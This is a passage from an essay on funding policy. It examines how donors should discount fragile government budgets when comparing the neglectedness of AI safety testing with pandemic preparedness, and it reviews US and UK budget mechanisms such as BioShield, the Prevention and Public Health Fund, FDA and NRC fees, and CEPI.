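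Those guesses also assumed a long wait, because Ord was relying on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody knows when AI will start to transform the world and that people should plan their work with that uncertainty in mind. There is therefore no single correct period over which to count resources for AI safety. For example, a funding cut in 2029 would matter if the most important decisions are made in 2040, but not if they are made in 2028.

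### How long the work lasts

Whether past spending should count depends on how quickly its results lose value. Let K be the remaining value of everything a programme has paid for, in millions of dollars, d the share of that value lost each year, and B the annual budget. Then:

K this year = (1 − d) × K last year + B

If the programme has to redo all its work every year, d is 1 and K is this year's budget. If its results never lose value, d is 0 and K is the sum of all past budgets. Annual spending and total spending are therefore two extremes of the same calculation, and most work falls between them.

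Stockpiled drugs expire, staff leave, and a test of one AI model becomes less useful once the developer releases a new model. Published methods and software last longer, although the software needs maintenance. Suppose a programme has received $100 million a year for long enough that K has stopped growing, and its budget then falls permanently to $20 million a year. The table shows the effect after five years, in millions of dollars. The last column substitutes K for S in the logarithmic formula.

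| Share of value lost each year | K before the cut | K five years later | Marginal value multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 500 | 231 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1,638 | 1.2 |

The same cut makes the problem five times as neglected if the work must be redone each year, but barely changes its neglectedness if the work lasts. A fragile budget for free testing software is therefore less worrying than an equally fragile budget for disease investigators.

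### A budget with an uncertain future

Suppose a government gives a programme $100 million in year 1. Each year after that, there is a 30 percent chance that the government will permanently cut the budget to $20 million. These figures are illustrative. The expected budget in year n, in millions of dollars, is 20 + 80 × 0.7^(n−1).

| Year | Chance that the full budget remains | Expected budget, $ million |
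|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100.0 |
| 2 | 70% | 76.0 |
| 3 | 49% | 59.2 |
| 4 | 34% | 47.4 |
| 5 | 24% | 39.2 |
| Total | | 321.8 |

The expected five-year total is about $322 million. Assuming that the first year's budget would continue gives $500 million, which is 55 percent too high.

The $322 million is an average of five possible totals. The programme has a 24 percent chance of getting the whole $500 million and a 30 percent chance of getting only $180 million, if the cut comes in the second year. The other possible totals are $260 million, $340 million and $420 million. Marginal value depends on this spread as well as on the average.

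### Why the average budget gives the wrong answer

Take a simpler case, in which next year's budget is equally likely to be $100 million or $20 million and nobody else pays for the work. A donor has to decide now whether to add money next year. There are three ways to calculate the value of an extra $1 million:

| Method | Calculation | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| Take $100 million at face value | k/100 | 0.010k |
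| Average the two budgets first | k/60 | 0.017k |
| Average the two marginal values | ½ × k/100 + ½ × k/20 | 0.030k |

The correct answer is 0.03k, three times the face-value figure. The donor's money will join a budget of either $100 million or $20 million. At $100 million, the programme can already afford its best projects, so the extra money does only 0.01k of good. At $20 million, good projects are still waiting for funds, so the extra money does 0.05k. The correct answer is the average of these two values. Averaging the budgets first gives $60 million, a budget the programme never has, and understates the donation's value because money does more good after a cut.

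The two cases don't balance out because k/S rises increasingly fast as S falls. Compared with a guaranteed budget of $60 million, the low budget raises marginal value by 0.033k, while the high budget lowers it by less than 0.007k. Jensen's inequality is the general rule that, for a curve that bends this way, the average of the values is at least as high as the value at the average. The single budget that gives the correct average marginal value here is about $33 million, because k/33.3 is 0.03k.

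The correction is smaller over a longer period. If S is the five-year total from the earlier example, marginal value is 0.0020k at face value and 0.0031k at the expected total of $322 million. Averaging marginal value over the possible totals gives 0.0036k, about 1.8 times the face-value figure.

The difference also shrinks if the problem has other funders. If they reliably provide $200 million next year, so that S is either $300 million or $220 million, the correct marginal value is only 18 percent above the face-value figure, even though the government might cut its own contribution by four-fifths. If returns diminish as slowly as in the GiveWell model, the original threefold difference falls to a factor of about 1.4.

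Even a threefold difference adds only about one point to a problem's score on 80,000 Hours' scale. The organization treats a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call, and is reasonably confident in the comparison only when the gap is at least four.

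## Whether fragile spending should be discounted

The fourth premise, that neglectedness depends on future resources as well as this year's, is true for anyone who uses neglectedness to estimate marginal value. People who define neglectedness as current spending can reject the premise, but they will still have to consider future budgets at a later step because, as Oesterheld argues, current spending matters only as a proxy for what extra resources would achieve.

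As a general rule, people should count fragile spending at less than its face value. "Discount" is a slightly misleading word for this, though, because a good forecast of future spending will sometimes be higher than the present level. The adjustment will also often be too small to change which of two causes ranks higher.

### What published comparisons do

Published comparisons of causes sometimes mention that funding may not last, but they have no standard way of adjusting for it. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that American spending on biodefence grew from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. It describes AI safety as more neglected than biosecurity, even after AI safety's rapid growth since 2023. The comparison is based on the current size of the two fields and does not adjust for how long the funding in either is likely to last.

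Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, pays more attention to politics. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, its guide for donors, quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND research institute and a former White House official, as saying in 2023 that policymakers were suffering from "pandemic fatigue". Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, described the same mood in government. Other things being equal, Founders Pledge recommends projects that can win broad and lasting political support. This advice concerns which biosecurity projects to fund, not how much government spending to count when comparing biosecurity with other causes.

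Among cause comparisons, the one by SoGive, which analyses charities for donors, comes closest to forecasting how long preparedness funding will last. In the summer of 2020, SoGive interviewed staff at four organisations that work on extreme biological risks. It had expected COVID-19 to bring in so many donors that the field would become less attractive to new ones, but the interviewees had seen little sign of this. Several also expected governments to go from panic to neglect again. SoGive thought a crisis as large as COVID-19 would protect preparedness funding for much longer than earlier outbreaks had, perhaps until the funding became institutionalised and hard to cut. It concluded that the field was, if anything, slightly more attractive to donors than before.

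Six years later, SoGive's forecast looks right for emergency vaccines and drugs, whose regular budgets kept most of their gains, and wrong for staff in health departments and hospitals. One interviewee, Catherine Rhodes of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, thought there might be three to five years in which things could change. That was a good guess for the United States, where much of the main preparedness law lapsed after about three years and the administration tried to cancel $11.4 billion in grants after nearly five. SoGive and Rhodes were both partly right because they forecast preparedness as a whole and its parts fared differently, so forecasts for particular kinds of programme would have been more useful.

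None of these works proposes a rule for counting public money that may not last. An argument for one has to combine research on related questions, mainly how to value work when nobody knows how much others will do later.

### The case for discounting

One useful piece is a formula in Cotton-Barratt's 2014 work on research funding. Let R(n) be the amount that other funders will spend on a problem in year n. If they would solve it in that year, an extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) of a year. At $100 million a year, an extra $1 million saves about four days. At $20 million a year, it saves about 18. If p(n) is the chance that the solution would arrive in year n and B(n) is the yearly benefit of having it, then:

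value of an extra dollar today = the sum, over all future years, of p(n) × B(n) ÷ R(n)

A future cut makes R(n) smaller, which raises the value of today's dollar. It also makes a solution in that year less likely, so p(n) falls and partly cancels the gain. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, the remaining gain depends on how much funders have spent in total by then. Suppose they have spent $500 million so far. Five more years at $100 million a year would bring the total to $1 billion, while five years at $20 million a year would bring it to $600 million. By that point, the extra dollar does about 1.7 times as much good as it would have done without the cut, not five times as much.

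*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) addresses uncertainty about r, everything that people will spend before they need the solution. When the chance of success from an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/r, the right quantity to use is the expected value of 1/r. Under this rule, a budget that is equally likely to be $100 million or $20 million counts as about $33 million. The paper considers uncertainty about when advanced AI would arrive, not budget cuts, but the mathematics is the same whatever makes r uncertain.

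Counting pledges in full can also mislead donors about what a fund needs now. *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025), by the Independent Panel that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, warned that one international fund might not be viable if the United States did not deliver the support it had pledged. A donor who counted that pledge as money in hand might have thought the fund needed no help.

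The discount matters most for work that nobody can do later. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour*, a short online post, argues that neglectedness should cover all future effort on a problem, including work by future AI systems. The post lists four features that stop people from leaving a problem for later:

- The problem has a deadline.
- People need the solution before AI reaches a certain level of ability, perhaps because they need it in order to use such AI safely.
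- AI systems can't do the work, or people wouldn't trust them to.
- Nobody is likely to assign AI to the problem, for example because it is obscure or taboo.

The post's example of work with a deadline is testing AI models before release, which is a large part of what AI safety institutes do. If an institute loses half its testers in 2029 and gets the money back in 2031, it can't go back and do pre-release tests on models that are already out. A cut therefore does damage even if a later increase leaves total spending over the period unchanged.

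### Budgets can also rise

Discounting fragile spending assumes that budgets mostly fall. Anyone who discounted the UK institute's level 2025 budget because they thought political interest was fading would not have expected the extra £120 million in 2026. People comparing causes need a forecast that covers increases as well as cuts.

Uncertainty can justify a discount even when increases and cuts roughly balance. Suppose a programme receives $100 million a year. There is a 30 percent chance that its budget will halve, a 20 percent chance that it will double, and a 50 percent chance that it will stay the same. The expected budget is $105 million, slightly more than today's. But if returns are logarithmic, the average marginal value is:

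0.3 × k/50 + 0.5 × k/100 + 0.2 × k/200 = 0.012k

A guaranteed budget of about $83 million would give the same value, so a donor should count the programme as receiving that amount. If the chance of doubling were 50 percent and the chance of halving 10 percent, the equivalent budget would be about $118 million, and the donor should count the programme at more than its face value.

Preparedness funding has usually surged after an outbreak began, too late to prepare for that outbreak. If AI safety budgets surge only after serious accidents, the new money may help prevent the next accident but not the one that prompted it. A forecast of total spending to 2035 could therefore be high and still include very little money for the years before a disaster.

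### Comparing two causes

Anyone who discounts AI safety budgets for political risk has to discount pandemic budgets for it too. Suppose one cause, such as government testing of AI, receives $200 million a year and another, such as pandemic preparedness, receives $2 billion. These figures and the percentages below are illustrative.

| Share of its budget each cause is expected to keep | First cause | Second cause | Ratio |
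|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | $120 million | $1,200 million | 1 to 10 |
| 90% and 50% | $180 million | $1,000 million | 1 to 5.6 |
| 50% and 90% | $100 million | $1,800 million | 1 to 18 |

If both causes keep 60 percent, the ratio is the same as before the discount. Fragility affects the comparison only when one cause's money is more fragile than the other's. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, the smaller cause starts 2 points ahead on neglectedness. That lead falls to 1.5 points in the second case and rises to 2.5 in the third, so even a large difference in durability changes it by about half a point.

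It is hard to say whether AI safety or pandemic preparedness has the more fragile funding. The US AI centre has no budget line of its own, while several preparedness programmes have existed for more than twenty years. But nobody has yet seen a lasting fall in either AI institute's budget, and the grants that pay for health department staff have shrunk for most of their history. A donor who discounts AI budgets but counts America's $27 billion of biodefence spending in full is assuming that AI funding is more fragile, which makes AI look more neglected than it would if both were treated equally.

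Percentages from past cases also need care, because they often describe how much of an increase a programme kept, not how much of its total budget. If a programme's budget rose from $1.5 billion to $2 billion after a crisis and it keeps half of the increase, it still has $1.75 billion, or 88 percent of its peak. A new AI safety institute had no budget before its first increase, so keeping half of that increase leaves it with only 50 percent of its peak. Applying 50 percent to both total budgets would greatly overstate the older programme's fragility.

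### Counting fragility twice

Someone who considers politics when judging tractability might count fragility again when judging neglectedness. According to 80,000 Hours, tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score because it requires predicting what a doubling of direct effort would achieve. Anyone making that prediction is likely to think about future budgets.

Suppose a programme that receives $100 million a year will soon receive only $50 million. An analyst corrects the neglectedness figure to $50 million, but still judges tractability by imagining what another $100 million would achieve. That sum would double today's budget but triple the reduced one. Under logarithmic returns, tripling a budget achieves about 1.6 times as much as doubling it, so the analyst overstates the value of an extra dollar by the same factor. Using $50 million as the baseline for both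 tractability and neglectedness removes the error. 80,000 Hours similarly advises analysts who weight effort by its relevance to the problem to use the same weighting for both factors.

SoGive's analysis shows how easily neglectedness and tractability mix. It treated new donors as a question of neglectedness and governments' willingness to act as a question of tractability. A reader who agreed with both judgements, and then discounted government budgets because political will was weak, would be counting the same opinion about governments twice.

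Fragility can legitimately affect both factors when a donation pays for advocacy. Suppose a campaign persuades a legislature to add $10 million a year to a programme. The campaign wins $100 million if the increase lasts ten years, but only $30 million if the legislature removes it after three. Fragile politics therefore makes lobbying for public money less valuable and paying for the work directly more valuable. Founders Pledge generally favours advocacy because advocacy can redirect budgets far larger than a donor's own, so its advice to look for lasting political support matters a great deal to the donors who follow it.

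### When donors fill the gap

The calculations so far assume that governments ignore private donations. Cotton-Barratt makes the same assumption, calling it "unresponsive funding", and acknowledges that it could be wrong in either direction. An extra donation probably has little effect on other funders in the very short term. Over a few years it might attract them by showing that the work is worthwhile, and in the long run it might displace them because the best opportunities have already been funded.

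Suppose a donor gives $10 million to test AI models. If the government responds by spending $5 million less than it otherwise would, total funding for testing rises by only $5 million. If the test results instead persuade ministers to spend $5 million more, it rises by $15 million. The donation's effect could therefore vary threefold, even without considering whether the public budget is fragile.

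Money that a donation displaces isn't necessarily wasted. When researchers solve a problem and free up funds, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the value of those funds by a factor V for how useful their next use will be. In an example about a malaria vaccine, V is 0.8, assuming the money would go to other fairly good projects. We can apply the same factor to the $5 million the government saves. With a V of 0.8, the donor has achieved the equivalent of $9 million, but if the savings go back to the treasury for general spending, V might be 0.1 and the equivalent would be $5.5 million.

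There is little evidence on how often governments respond in either way. The White House has argued that states should pay for their own hospital preparedness, which shows that another possible payer can at least serve as a reason for a cut. Donors who visibly replaced lost public money might provide the same reason. But they can also prevent cuts by paying for advocacy, or by keeping a team together until a legislature restores its funding. Displacement is less of a worry where governments spend hardly anything. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that without philanthropists, work on the worst biological risks is "not going to get funded".

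Private money is also fragile, so a donor who discounts only government budgets will get the comparison wrong. Founders Pledge reports that biosecurity lost millions of dollars through the collapse of philanthropic bodies linked to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, and the withdrawal of other funders. Money has also continued to come in. In 2026, Coefficient Giving invited new proposals for preventing and responding to engineered biological threats, partly because AI might help people create new biological weapons. Its support depends on the priorities of a few people, so it could outlast a government programme or end sooner.

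### If advanced AI arrives soon

The case for discounting AI safety budgets depends partly on when AI will start to transform the world, and forecasters disagree widely about that. Ord's *Broad Timelines* and the discussion below it give a range of views from early 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 28 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive during the US presidential term ending in January 2029. He gave 35 percent to the next term, 13 percent to the one after that and 24 percent to later dates. Another commenter gave about a 50 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years.

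The size of the discount depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose a programme will receive $100 million a year for two years, after which a new government will cut it to $20 million a year. If AI arrives at the end of the second year, the programme will have received $200 million whether or not anyone foresaw the cut. If AI arrives at the end of the tenth year, the programme will have received $360 million, rather than the $1 billion it would have received without the cut. The table shows the average marginal value for two probabilities of early arrival, assuming logarithmic returns.

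| Chance that AI arrives in year 2 | Value at face value | Value allowing for the cut | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0022k | 0.0034k | 1.6 times |
| 70% | 0.0038k | 0.0043k | 1.1 times |

The correction nearly disappears when AI is likely to arrive early. An extra dollar is also worth more in that case, because there is less time to spend money on the problem. This is the main argument in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper for working on early scenarios, even unlikely ones.

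For that paper, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the quantities involved. Their median view was that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that. But they thought current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the later scenario would receive ten times as many resources in total. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable. In a second model, in which work done today leads to more work later, work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates are more than a decade old and varied a lot, with the ratio of resources ranging from 1.4 to 30. Still, the two models show why the answer depends on whether present spending helps a field grow.

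Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, similarly distinguishes between money and people. It considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It favours preparing for timelines of two to ten years to reduce the risk that AI systems take control from humans. It recommends that people who can start useful work immediately focus on the early part of that range and that funders focus on the later part, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. If this is right, whether public budgets last matters more to a donor planning several years of grants than to a researcher who can start testing models next month.

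The note also gives a reason to expect public spending to grow. If AI takes longer to arrive, governments will have more time to notice the danger and respond. A donor who expects transformative AI in 2040 might therefore predict more government money than there is today, even if some of the current institutes lose their funding before then.

Durability still deserves some weight even if transformative AI might arrive early. Ord points out that a book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late to matter keeps 80 percent of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's figures, there was a 72 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive after January 2029, in which case budgets in 2029 could still affect how it went.

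### Money that stays but changes purpose

A budget that has been refocused needs a separate adjustment for how much of it still reduces the risk in question, whatever its chance of surviving. Two donors should be able to agree that the UK institute will probably keep its £60 million a year, even if one values its work on fraud and child abuse highly and the other counts only research on catastrophic risks.

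If the second donor thinks that 70 percent of the institute's work is relevant, that donor should count £42 million a year before allowing for possible cuts. Calling the other £18 million "fragile" would be wrong, because it may be secure.

Biosecurity has a precedent for this kind of adjustment. Gregory Lewis, who contributed to 80,000 Hours' work on pandemics, estimated that the world spent a quality-adjusted $1 billion or so a year on reducing the most catastrophic biological risks, mostly through broader programmes that happened to be especially useful against them. 80,000 Hours also cites biodefence totals many times larger. The choice of figure affects a comparison with AI safety far more than any plausible discount for political fragility.

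For the US centre, a donor should use a range from close to zero to most of the budget, because outsiders can't tell whether anyone acts on its unpublished results.

### A procedure

People comparing causes can account for all this with a fairly short calculation. The illustrative causes with $200 million and $2 billion a year show how it works.

1. Decide when the work has to be finished, and count only money that will arrive by then. If the date is uncertain, repeat the calculation for an early date and a late one.

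2. Separate baseline funding from one-off money. Suppose $60 million of the first cause's budget and $200 million of the second's come from temporary grants that will end within two years. In later years the baselines are $140 million and $1,800 million, so the ratio is already about 1 to 13.

3. Estimate how much of each baseline will last, using similar programmes over a similar number of years. For example, the American state preparedness grants looked durable three years after their peak but much less so after seventeen, and they are a poor guide to budgets for emergency vaccines and drugs. Convert shares of an increase into shares of the whole budget, and include the chance of a rise. The same budget figure should then be used for tractability.

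4. Estimate separately what share of the money goes to work that reduces the risk in question. In this example it is 100 percent for both causes.

5. Report a range. If each cause might keep between 50 and 90 percent of its baseline, the first will have $70 million to $126 million and the second $900 million to $1,620 million. The ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 7 to 1 to 23.

6. Check whether the ranking changes within that range. This depends on how the causes compare in importance and tractability, as the table shows.

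| Second cause's advantage in importance and tractability combined | Where an extra dollar does more good |
|---|---|
| 4 times | First cause, throughout the range |
| 15 times | Depends on which budget lasts |
| 50 times | Second cause, throughout the range |

Spending much time on better budget forecasts is worthwhile only in the middle row. Even there, the range from 7 to 23 covers about one point on 80,000 Hours' scale, well within what 80,000 Hours treats as a close call. A donor in that position could reasonably choose between the causes on other grounds, such as which one has a good project ready to fund.

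## Budget arrangements meant to make safety money last

Donors can only forecast whether public money will last, but legislatures can try to make it last. They have used arrangements such as ten-year funds and fees on industry, mostly to shield programmes from the yearly budget vote. A later government can undo any of these, but some are harder to undo than others.

### Ten years of money in advance

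An advance appropriation provides money now for use in later years. Congress made one for Project BioShield, the programme that buys emergency vaccines and drugs. Few customers other than the government would buy an anthrax treatment, so companies had to believe that the government could still pay when the product was ready. HHS could agree on a price and quantity up to eight years (later ten) before delivery, and pay up to half the contract's value as the company reached milestones. To back these contracts, Congress set aside $5.593 billion in a Special Reserve Fund for 2004 to 2013.

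HHS committed $3.309 billion of this to buying vaccines and drugs, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014). Congress removed another $2.291 billion, or 41 percent of the original sum. It rescinded only $25 million and moved the rest to other biodefence work:

- $1,825 million went to BARDA, mostly to develop products that were not yet ready to buy.
- $304 million went to NIH for basic research.
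- $137 million went to pandemic flu.

Nearly all the money therefore stayed within preparedness. But the transfers meant that Congress did not have to find new money for BARDA's work on these threats. Congress first funded that work directly in 2014, after the reserve had expired.

Congress made all of these withdrawals except the rescissions between 2009 and 2013. By then HHS was committing money much more slowly than expected, and over the whole decade it averaged $330 million a year instead of $560 million. In 2006 it had cancelled its first contract, an $879 million deal with VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine, after the company missed a milestone. Congress can easily take money from a large unspent balance, as health departments found when it rescinded COVID-19 funds in 2023. The Congressional Research Service warned that a longer advance appropriation might make such transfers more likely.

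When the reserve expired, Congress authorised another $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, the same $560 million a year on average, but appropriated only $255 million for 2014. BARDA also received $415 million directly that year, which made the shortfall less severe. BioShield's annual budget then grew to $780 million in 2022, according to Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025), and $850 million in 2026, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). After inflation, the $825 million it received in 2025 was worth about as much as the promised $560 million was in 2008, and about 1.7 times what HHS had committed in an average year.

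BioShield has therefore done better under annual votes than under the advance fund that was supposed to protect it from them. The fund may still deserve some of the credit, since it helped create the companies that now lobby for the annual money. Developers told Congress that an advance fund made it easier to raise capital from investors. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that NASA and the Defense Department buy complex things over many years with annual budgets. In 2014, Congress kept one useful feature of the fund by giving the new annual money no expiry date, so HHS could hold it until a product was ready. Annual votes still leave the programme exposed to cuts, and the White House has asked to reduce its funding to $725 million in 2027.

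### A permanent fund that Congress kept cutting

The Prevention and Public Health Fund was a more ambitious attempt. Public health advocates wanted guaranteed money outside the annual budget, and a Senate committee proposed $80 billion over ten years. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, promised $15 billion over ten years in mandatory funding, with annual payments rising from $500 million in 2010 to $2 billion in 2015 and staying there permanently. Most of the money has gone to the CDC for work such as vaccination and reducing smoking, so the fund is better evidence about mandatory funding than about preparedness.

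The table compares, in millions of dollars, the 2010 promise with what the fund paid out. The figures up to 2023 are from the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024), and the 2026 payment is from its *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

| Fiscal year | Promised in 2010 | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 500 | 500 |
| 2012 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 1,250 | 949 |
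| 2015 | 2,000 | 927 |
| 2019 | 2,000 | 844 |
| 2023 | 2,000 | 943 |
| 2026 | 2,000 | 1,438 |

From 2010 to 2023 the fund paid out $12.3 billion of a promised $23 billion, or 53 percent. Congress removed about $10 billion by amending the law five times. Automatic cuts across many federal programmes, known as sequestration, took another $0.7 billion.

Congress first amended the law in February 2012, cutting $6.25 billion from the fund over nine years, according to the American Public Health Association (2015). CDC's *The Prevention and Public Health Fund* explains that the savings helped to extend unemployment benefits and delay a cut in payments to doctors from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The fund's permanence had made it vulnerable, because cancelling money promised for future years counted as a saving that legislators could spend on something with better-organised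 supporters. Under current law the fund will not reach $2 billion a year until after 2029, about fifteen years late.

The executive branch could redirect the money too. In 2013 the health secretary spent $454 million, nearly half of that year's total, on enrolling people in health insurance, which angered the fund's supporters as well as its opponents. Since 2014 Congress has decided each year how to divide the money. It has mostly favoured the same programmes, but their funding has not always kept up with inflation. The part closest to preparedness, $40 million a year for epidemiologists and laboratories, stayed the same from 2014 to 2023, so inflation reduced its value by over a fifth.

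The fund also probably gave public health little extra money. After inflation, CDC's core budget stayed at or below its 2010 level through 2023, and public health groups have argued that Congress used the fund to replace ordinary appropriations. The 2026 budget fits that argument. The fund's payment to CDC rose by $212 million, but CDC's core budget, which includes that payment, fell by $21 million (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so Congress must have cut the rest of that budget by about $233 million. The fund may still have prevented deeper cuts, and Congress refused the White House's request to abolish it in 2026.

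### Fees on the regulated industry

Fees have provided more durable money than either fund. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, and Congress later extended fees to medical devices, tobacco and other goods. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), fees provide 52 percent of the agency's 2026 budget ($3,641 million of $7,069 million) and 73 percent of its budget for human drugs. Between 2021 and 2026, fee income grew by 32 percent, while appropriations grew by 4 percent, much less than inflation.

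To keep fees from replacing public money, Congress lets the FDA collect them only if appropriations stay at or above a set baseline, a condition that American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* calls a trigger. This discourages cuts, but a small cut below the baseline could do much more damage by stopping the fees too. Citeline's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that FDA staff worried about a related spending condition under the House's plan for 2026 and thought the agency might have to cut work other than product reviews to meet it. The agency does have a reserve. According to its financial report, in 2025 it collected $1,458 million in prescription drug fees, spent $1,360 million and carried forward $414 million, enough for more than three months.

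The main objection to fees is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so rejecting one drug doesn't directly cost the agency money. Companies are more likely to gain influence when the fees are renewed, because the agency negotiates with the industry's trade groups before each renewal. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current authority expires in September 2027, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*.

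In the current talks, the companies have asked for slower growth in fees and more accountability, according to the FDA's minutes. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*, from a professional society for people who work on regulation, reports that in February 2026 the companies also asked why the FDA had spent more fee money on payroll in 2025 despite staff cuts. These are reasonable questions from those who pay the fees, but they give companies a say in how much their regulator can spend. They are not evidence that the FDA has approved drugs it should have rejected.

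The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies even more on industry for its funding. Apart from certain excluded activities, it has to recover nearly all of its budget from fees. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the amount at $818.8 million out of $971.5 million, or 84 percent. About three-quarters of this comes from annual charges on licence holders, and the rest from charges for specific work such as reviews and inspections. The arrangement saves taxpayers money, but Congress can still cut the NRC's budget because it decides the budget before the commission sets fees to recover it.

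It also did not prevent a loss of staff. The NRC's budget rose by 3 percent in 2026, but it lost about 121 of the staff working directly on its main programmes, or 7 percent, mainly because people accepted the government's offer of paid resignation or left voluntarily. The commission raised its standard hourly charge from $318 to $337 because it had fewer staff to spread the costs over.

A president can also change the terms of fee funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set fixed caps on fees for licensing reviews, and the commission adopted them in June 2026. It presented the rule as a way to lower barriers for nuclear projects (NRC, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, had objected to the proposed rule. It pointed out that a 2024 law made reviews cheaper for new reactor designs and provided for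 public money to cover the difference, but did not authorise caps. If a review costs more than its cap, the commission will have to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

### Other ways to protect a budget

Statutory authorisation is the weakest of the common arrangements. BioShield received less than half of its average authorised amount in 2014, and the White House pandemic office has no staff even though the law establishing it is still in force. Obernolte's bill would likewise allow Congress to fund the US centre but not require it to.

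Long-term plans bind governments even less. A 2013 law required health officials to prepare five-year budgets for emergency vaccines and drugs. In April 2026, the White House requested $3.3 billion for the entire Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) in 2027, $356 million less than in 2026. Three months later, the July 2026 edition of the five-year budget reported a $33.5 billion shortfall.

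Congress gave preparedness money stronger protection in its 2026 health spending law. It usually lists programme amounts in an accompanying statement. Agencies normally follow this statement, but it typically lacks the force of law. This time Congress made many of those amounts legally binding, including CDC's preparedness lines, and told HHS to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties. Congress must renew these protections in each year's spending law, but they address the problem of officials withholding or redirecting money it has already approved.

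Ministers can revise a British multi-year settlement without persuading a separate legislature. They raised the funding in the UK institute's four-year plan after only a year, and could have cut it just as easily.

Some campaigners have tried to stop preparedness from competing with other spending. When Congress caps total appropriations, more money for laboratories means less for something else. During COVID-19, Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, proposed a "health defense operations" category that would not count towards the caps. Congress did not adopt it, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 had already created exempt accounts for medical research at NIH and new work at the FDA. In 2026, the last year of the NIH account, Congress appropriated the full $226 million allowed. The FDA account ended a year earlier, and the agency's total appropriations then fell by $150 million. The Cures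 Act also cut the Prevention and Public Health Fund.

Exemptions are useful only while caps are in force, and the most recent ones with automatic enforcement covered 2024 and 2025.

International funds spread the risk across several governments. CEPI, the vaccine coalition, started in 2017 with $460 million from Norway, Germany, Japan and two large foundations. Donors pledge money for several years and CEPI decides which vaccines to support, so it can continue a project when one donor loses interest. It asked for $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, and donors pledged about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising event in March 2022. Norway also made a long-term pledge that backed bonds, which gave CEPI the money years before Norway had to pay it. But CEPI has to persuade its donors again for each new strategy, and the Pandemic Fund has the same problem. New financial instruments are unlikely to solve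 it on their own. Fan and colleagues identified 23 that funders used for health during COVID-19, when most of the money went to the response.

The table sets what happened to the money beside who can undo each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Result | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| BioShield reserve, 2004–13 | 59% spent as intended | Congress, in any spending law |
| Prevention and Public Health Fund, 2010–23 | 53% of the promise paid | Congress, by amending the law |
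| FDA fees, 2021–26 | Up 32% | Congress, by changing the law or, for medical products, not renewing it |
| NRC fees, 2026 | 84% of the budget | Congress, or the president on some terms |
| BioShield authorisation, 2014 | 46% of the yearly average provided | Congress, by appropriating less |
| British settlement | Replaced by a larger one after a year | Ministers |
| NIH exempt account, 2026 | 100% of the authorised sum provided | Congress, by not appropriating it |
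| CEPI appeal, 2022 | About 43% pledged at the main event | Each donor separately |

### What might suit an AI safety institute

The most practical improvement for the US centre would be a statute combined with a binding minimum in each year's spending law. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish but wouldn't guarantee it any money. Congress currently suggests "up to" $10 million, and a legally binding "no less than" $10 million would stop NIST from spending less. Multi-year funding would also help the centre, which has trouble hiring specialists, because it would not have to spend everything by the end of September.

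A short advance appropriation could work better for the centre than the ten-year one did for BioShield. BioShield's spending was irregular because it depended on when products were ready, and large balances built up. The centre's costs are steadier, since they are mostly salaries and computing. Two or three years of funding would cover a change of government without leaving much unspent money for Congress to take, provided the centre could hire quickly enough to use it.

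The UK institute has a larger budget but less legal protection, because it is part of a government department. A statute could require ministers to maintain a testing body and explain any large cut to Parliament, but a government with a majority could still change the law.

Fees could raise much more, but they suit the present system of voluntary testing poorly, because charging companies for tests gives them another reason to refuse. The institute would also depend heavily on a few companies. If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, losing one would cut the institute's income by $20 million. The FDA and the NRC collect fees from far more companies, so they depend less on any single one.

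A compulsory levy would charge all large developers, not just the companies that volunteer. Governments could base it on revenue or computing power and collect it through the treasury, so that no company negotiated directly with its tester. But if the legislature decided how much the institute could spend, as Congress does with the NRC, the levy would do little to protect the budget. Letting the institute keep the money would protect its budget better from legislators but make it more dependent on the industry. The FDA's system carries some of both risks.

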